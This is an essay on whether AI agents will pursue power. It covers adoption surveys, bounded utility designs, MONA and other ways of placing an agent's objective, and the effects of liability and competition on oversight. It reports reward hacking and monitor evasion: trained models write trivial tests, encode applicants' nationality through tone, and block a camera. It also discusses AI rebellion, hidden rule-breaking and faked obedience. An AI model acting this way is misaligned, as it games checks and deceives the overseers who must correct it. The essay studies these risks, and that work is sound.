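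Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes systems in which a user states an aim in ordinary language, a language model writes a plan, and software carries out the plan and reports the results to the model. Tarsney expects people to choose such systems, whether or not intelligence requires agency, because they can replace human labour.

### How far customers have moved

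Use of Anthropic's models has shifted quickly from chat to agents. In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business uses through its programming interface were automation, where the customer hands over a task, compared with about half of uses on its chat website. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding work moving from the website to that interface, where use of its programming agent, Claude Code, had grown. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), most use was still conversation in mid-2025, but a year later sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks that the model carried out.

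However, users still set most of the goals that agents pursue. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to list the meaningful decisions in coding sessions. It found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These figures cover one company's customers in the field where agents are most advanced.

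Large firms are more cautious. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 501 senior leaders at US companies. Of these leaders, 42% said their companies were testing small numbers of agents, 43% were expanding their use and 15% had coordinated systems of agents in full production. Many companies in the last group used agents where both the risks and the returns were low. When asked what prevented wider use, 70% of leaders cited an inability to trust and govern agents, and 72% cited their data.

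Research by the payments news service PYMNTS also shows that companies use agents they don't fully trust. It found that 89% of large US companies use agentic AI, but 78% would limit agents to reading company directories, and only 20% would let them complete tasks, even with approval. The term "agent" is loosely defined in surveys like these, and executives may not know what their companies' programmers have already allowed agents to do.

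Most executives don't expect the caution to last. In the Deloitte survey, 61% thought that by 2030 agents would run most of their company's processes with little or no human involvement, though only 16% thought their processes were ready for this. If they are right, today's limits mostly reflect immature products. They may be wrong, because accepting responsibility for what autonomous agents do is much harder than expecting to use them.

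### Limits as part of what an agent wants

A designer can put a buyer's caution into the agent's preferences without making them inconsistent. Let $b(h)$ be the trade that an unrestricted profit-maximiser would make after the history $h$, and give another trading agent the utility function

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } b(h) \text{ is legal and } a=b(h)\\ 1 & \text{if } b(h) \text{ is illegal and } a \text{ is to make no trade}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

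This agent maximises its utility just as fully as the unrestricted one. It makes the same trades, except that it does nothing when the most profitable trade is illegal. Because the utility function depends on the whole history, it can also express rules that depend on past events, such as never being the first to break an agreement.

The limit may even increase profits. Suppose the unrestricted trader earns $10 million a year, $500,000 of it illegally, and has a 5% chance each year of a $50 million fine. Its average profit after fines is $7.5 million, while the law-abiding agent earns $9.5 million.

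Defenders of bounded agents think most buyers will want them. A buyer may suspect that an agent has the wrong values. Even a buyer who trusts its values may not trust its calculations, just as a manager doesn't want a new employee to break rules whenever they feel sure it is for the best. On many jobs, such as writing software, an agent loses almost nothing by caring only about the task.

Training is the harder part because developers get feedback on an agent's results much sooner than on whether it broke a rule. Profits come in every day, while a court may take years to rule on a trade. One solution is to train an unrestricted agent, then train a second one to imitate it except where it breaks a rule. Two training runs would be expensive but possible. This method doesn't help if the first agent could do serious harm before the second one exists.

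The pressure to limit AI systems will probably weaken as they approach superintelligence. Developers would find it harder to tell whether an agent had obeyed a rule such as "don't deceive us", so they couldn't reliably reward obedience. Owners who consider themselves responsible would also give the system broader authority, because its judgement would usually be better than theirs.

Tarsney gives a further reason for concern at that level. Suppose one option lets an agent reach outcomes A or B and another lets it reach B or C. Neither gives it more power in general, so nobody can predict its choice without knowing its goals. But an option that lets it reach *any* outcome is at least as good as every other, whatever its goals. Tarsney concludes that the theory of power-seeking predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. He assumes that agents maximise expected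 utility and have preferences only about final outcomes, so the prediction is weaker for an agent that also has preferences about how it reaches them.

### Rewarding the plan instead of the result

One way to train a bounded agent is to reward it for steps that an overseer considers sensible, whatever they lead to. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed this idea in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

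Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of present and expected future reward. In state $s$, MONA instead favours the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't enter the sum. The agent can still act with foresight, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

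In an experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not how thorough they were, and the reward for the program depended on how many of those tests it passed. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9, but the program then scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals, 1.5 and 1.9, and pushes the model towards trivial tests. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests, which are both 0.9, so it doesn't push the model towards either kind.

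In the experiment, the model with ordinary training learned to write easy tests, which gave it high scores, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the model scored lower during training but wrote better programs. The setting was artificial, because the model could already solve such problems, so the researchers had to prompt it to act as a bad programmer to give it something to learn.

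In another test, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide each one using only the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, which the monitor didn't catch. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The model trained with MONA made decisions that didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

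MONA's protection depends on not basing approval on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the hidden signals came back. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that simply contains the expected answers.

MONA's main drawback is that it discourages good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have marked it down. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that maximising step rewards guarantees the best final result only if a worse action never gets as much total step reward as a better one. MONA allows violations of this condition by design. Some stop the agent from cheating, while others make it miss a brilliant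 move. Developers wouldn't need MONA if the overseer could always tell these cases apart.

Good overseers are also hard to build. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied a small grid game in which an agent can block a camera to score twice. In the original results, an ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while one with a perfect overseer never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with versions that learned from examples. With the best of these, the agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, which probably explains much of the drop.

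*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) had a different aim but found a similar difficulty. Two training algorithms that give feedback on individual steps helped agents in a simple grid game, but didn't solve the same problem in more realistic programming and database tasks, where each step is harder to judge reliably.

A developer competing on performance therefore has little reason to use MONA now. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, because those systems can do only limited harm, which monitoring usually catches. They want the method ready for systems whose plans people can't evaluate. But MONA would probably reduce performance most in those systems, because they would have more good plans that nobody else understood.

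### Five other places to put the objective

Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for many years, proposes the design closest to an explicit maximiser. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, one module proposes a series of actions, a learned world model predicts their outcome, and a cost module scores the predicted outcome. The system adjusts the actions to minimise the predicted cost, carries out the first action and starts again. This is the umbrella machine's loop with a cost in place of a utility. Designers would permanently fix part of the cost, including safety terms, and the system would learn to estimate the rest.

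Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) showed part of this design working. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, it chose movements for a robot arm by predicting which would bring the scene closest to the picture. It picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in place 65% to 80% of the time. LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. The cost function for moving a cup is obvious, but scoring everything else people care about is still difficult, as it usually is for explicit maximisers.

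David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, propose in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions over months or years. A health assistant, for example, might take its reward from a user's heart rate, sleep and exercise. A second network would combine these measurements into a reward and adjust over time according to the user's satisfaction. They cite as evidence AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Silver has also left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Of the designs here, this one gives an agent the strongest incentive to account for the distant results of its actions, because its reward keeps arriving long after each action.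 The outcome then depends on whether users can correct the reward faster than the agent learns to exploit it.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, puts the objective in a program around a language model. The user supplies a program to improve and an automatic way to score it. Google's language model, Gemini, suggests changes, and the system runs and scores each new version and includes the best ones in later prompts. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. That is only 2% fewer, but applying the method repeatedly to 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes about 10% fewer multiplications. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The system as a whole optimises the score, although the language model only proposes text and doesn't change during the search.

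In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goal. It produces theories to explain what it observes and answers questions by averaging over them, weighted by their probability. For example, it might give a 90% probability to a theory on which an action has a 1% risk of serious harm, and 10% to a theory on which the risk is 60%. The average risk is then 6.9%. As a guardrail for an agent with a 5% risk limit, it would block the action, even though the risk is below the limit on the more likely theory.

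The guardrail is a good answer to Gwern's argument, because a Scientist AI in this role only has to predict agents' effects well enough, not outperform them. The guardrail would still slow agents down and reject some useful actions. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. The paper is a research plan rather than a report on a working system.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach. It accepts that an AI may end up as a maximiser with the wrong goal, and tries to shape its attitude to risk. The proposed utility function for wealth $w$ is

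$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$$

which rises towards 1 but never gets there, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 and wealth in dollars, $40 for certain is worth 0.33 and an even chance of $100 is worth 0.32, so the AI takes the $40.

Suppose this AI thinks a rebellion would have a 50% chance of winning it the universe and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it $x$ dollars. Rebellion is worth 0.5, since even the universe is worth no more than 1. Cooperation is worth more whenever

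$$0.51\,(1-e^{-0.01x})>0.5$$

which requires $x$ to exceed about $393. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, that comes to about ten cents a day. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would want over half the universe.

The AI shouldn't be too risk-averse, either. With $\alpha$ at 1, it would rather have a 99% chance of stealing $10 than a 51% chance of receiving $393. Forethought thinks that a wide range of values between these extremes would work, and that risk-averse AIs could still take sensible risks with other people's money. Hedge funds already pay cautious traders in ways that encourage them to do so.

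In replies to readers, Forethought stresses that the proposal is compatible with expected utility maximisation and contrasts it with quantilizers, which nobody yet knows how to train. One reader worried that buying off weaker AIs would remove warning shots, so the first rebellion would be one that succeeded. Forethought replied that an AI that accepted payment to reveal its real goals would be just as good a warning, without the damage.

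A more basic objection is that we want some AIs to care a great deal about large outcomes, such as whether the world avoids a catastrophe, and an AI satisfied with a few hundred dollars may not. The proposal also fails for a system that is almost certain it would win. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a co-author is unsure whether training could make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse, especially in situations far from their training. The case for trying is stronger for earlier systems.

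| Design | Where the objective sits | What learns | What has been shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | An overseer's approval of each step | The agent's policy | Less cheating in three small test settings |
| LeCun's objective-driven AI | A cost that the system minimises as it acts | A world model and part of the cost | Simple robot tasks |
| Silver and Sutton's experiential agents | Rewards from measured results | The agent's policy, and the reward network | Success in games and formal mathematics |
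| AlphaEvolve | A scoring program outside the model | Nothing during the search; it keeps the best programs | New algorithms and savings at Google |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | No goal about the world | Theories and their probabilities | A research plan |
| Forethought's risk-averse AIs | The AI's own preferences, with diminishing returns | The AI's attitude to risk | Calculations and proposed training methods |

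AlphaEvolve has the best practical record of the six, and it needed only a language model and a good way to score programs. Developers will probably build more searches like it wherever they can write a scoring program. The designs from LeCun and from Silver and Sutton would have to beat language models at ordinary work to displace them, and results with robot arms and formal proofs are little evidence that they will.

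### Races, liability and trust

Competition encourages developers to remove human oversight, but the risk of accidents discourages it. Suppose a company could save $10 million a year by letting its agents act without human approval, but this would bring a 2% annual risk of an accident that costs the company $200 million and other people $400 million. The company's own expected loss is $4 million a year, less than it would save, so it stops requiring approval. If the law makes it pay for everyone's losses, its expected loss rises to $12 million and it keeps the requirement.

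However, liability deters a company only up to the company's value. If the company is worth $300 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is at most $6 million and it drops the approval after all. Courts and insurers can discourage leaked data and botched payments, but they have much less effect on the disasters that the classical theory of AI risk is about, which would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue.

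Rules that apply before an accident avoid this problem. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems, although those duties have not yet taken effect. But requiring oversight doesn't guarantee that overseers have time to think. Gwern describes signs that the people supervising American military drones were starting to approve decisions without scrutiny because the air force couldn't recruit and keep enough of them to handle the work. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but expects the pressure to adopt them to return.

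Customer trust influences developers more than the classical theory usually allows for. A company that sells to banks and hospitals needs their repeat business, and an agent that empties an account or breaks the law is a bad product even if it doesn't threaten humanity. The surveys suggest that developers are already losing sales because customers lack trust, which gives them a commercial reason to work on agents that follow instructions. Preventing most of the failures that customers can see therefore serves both safety and profit.

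Customers can't see every risk an agent poses. If one developer's agent finishes 5% more tasks because it quietly ignores inconvenient rules, buyers may notice the 5% first. In war and high-frequency trading, buyers may knowingly accept the risk because a slower system loses. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 when its software malfunctioned. Gwern points out that no profitable firm in that business could have had enough people watching to prevent such failures. Knight lost its independence as a result, but trading firms kept using software that acts faster than people can.

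AI systems that help to design their successors may weaken these restraints further. AlphaEvolve has already cut Gemini's training time by 1% by finding a faster way to do some of the calculations. Language models might eventually discover a much more efficient design that learns little from human text. The restraints that buyers now value come partly from human text, so developers would have to recreate them in some other way, possibly in a hurry.

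If people keep whichever successor scores highest on ability tests, restrictions that lower the score will tend to disappear, even if nobody decides to remove them. People can also test for obedience, but a system that accepts a rule as part of what it wants and a system that follows the rule only because breaking it seems unwise for now may both pass.

A developer may also keep its best system for its own research. Customers then have no chance to reject it, and the public learns of its failures only if the developer reports them. The developer's staff would have to be cautious in place of buyers, while racing against rivals who might also be keeping their best systems for research.
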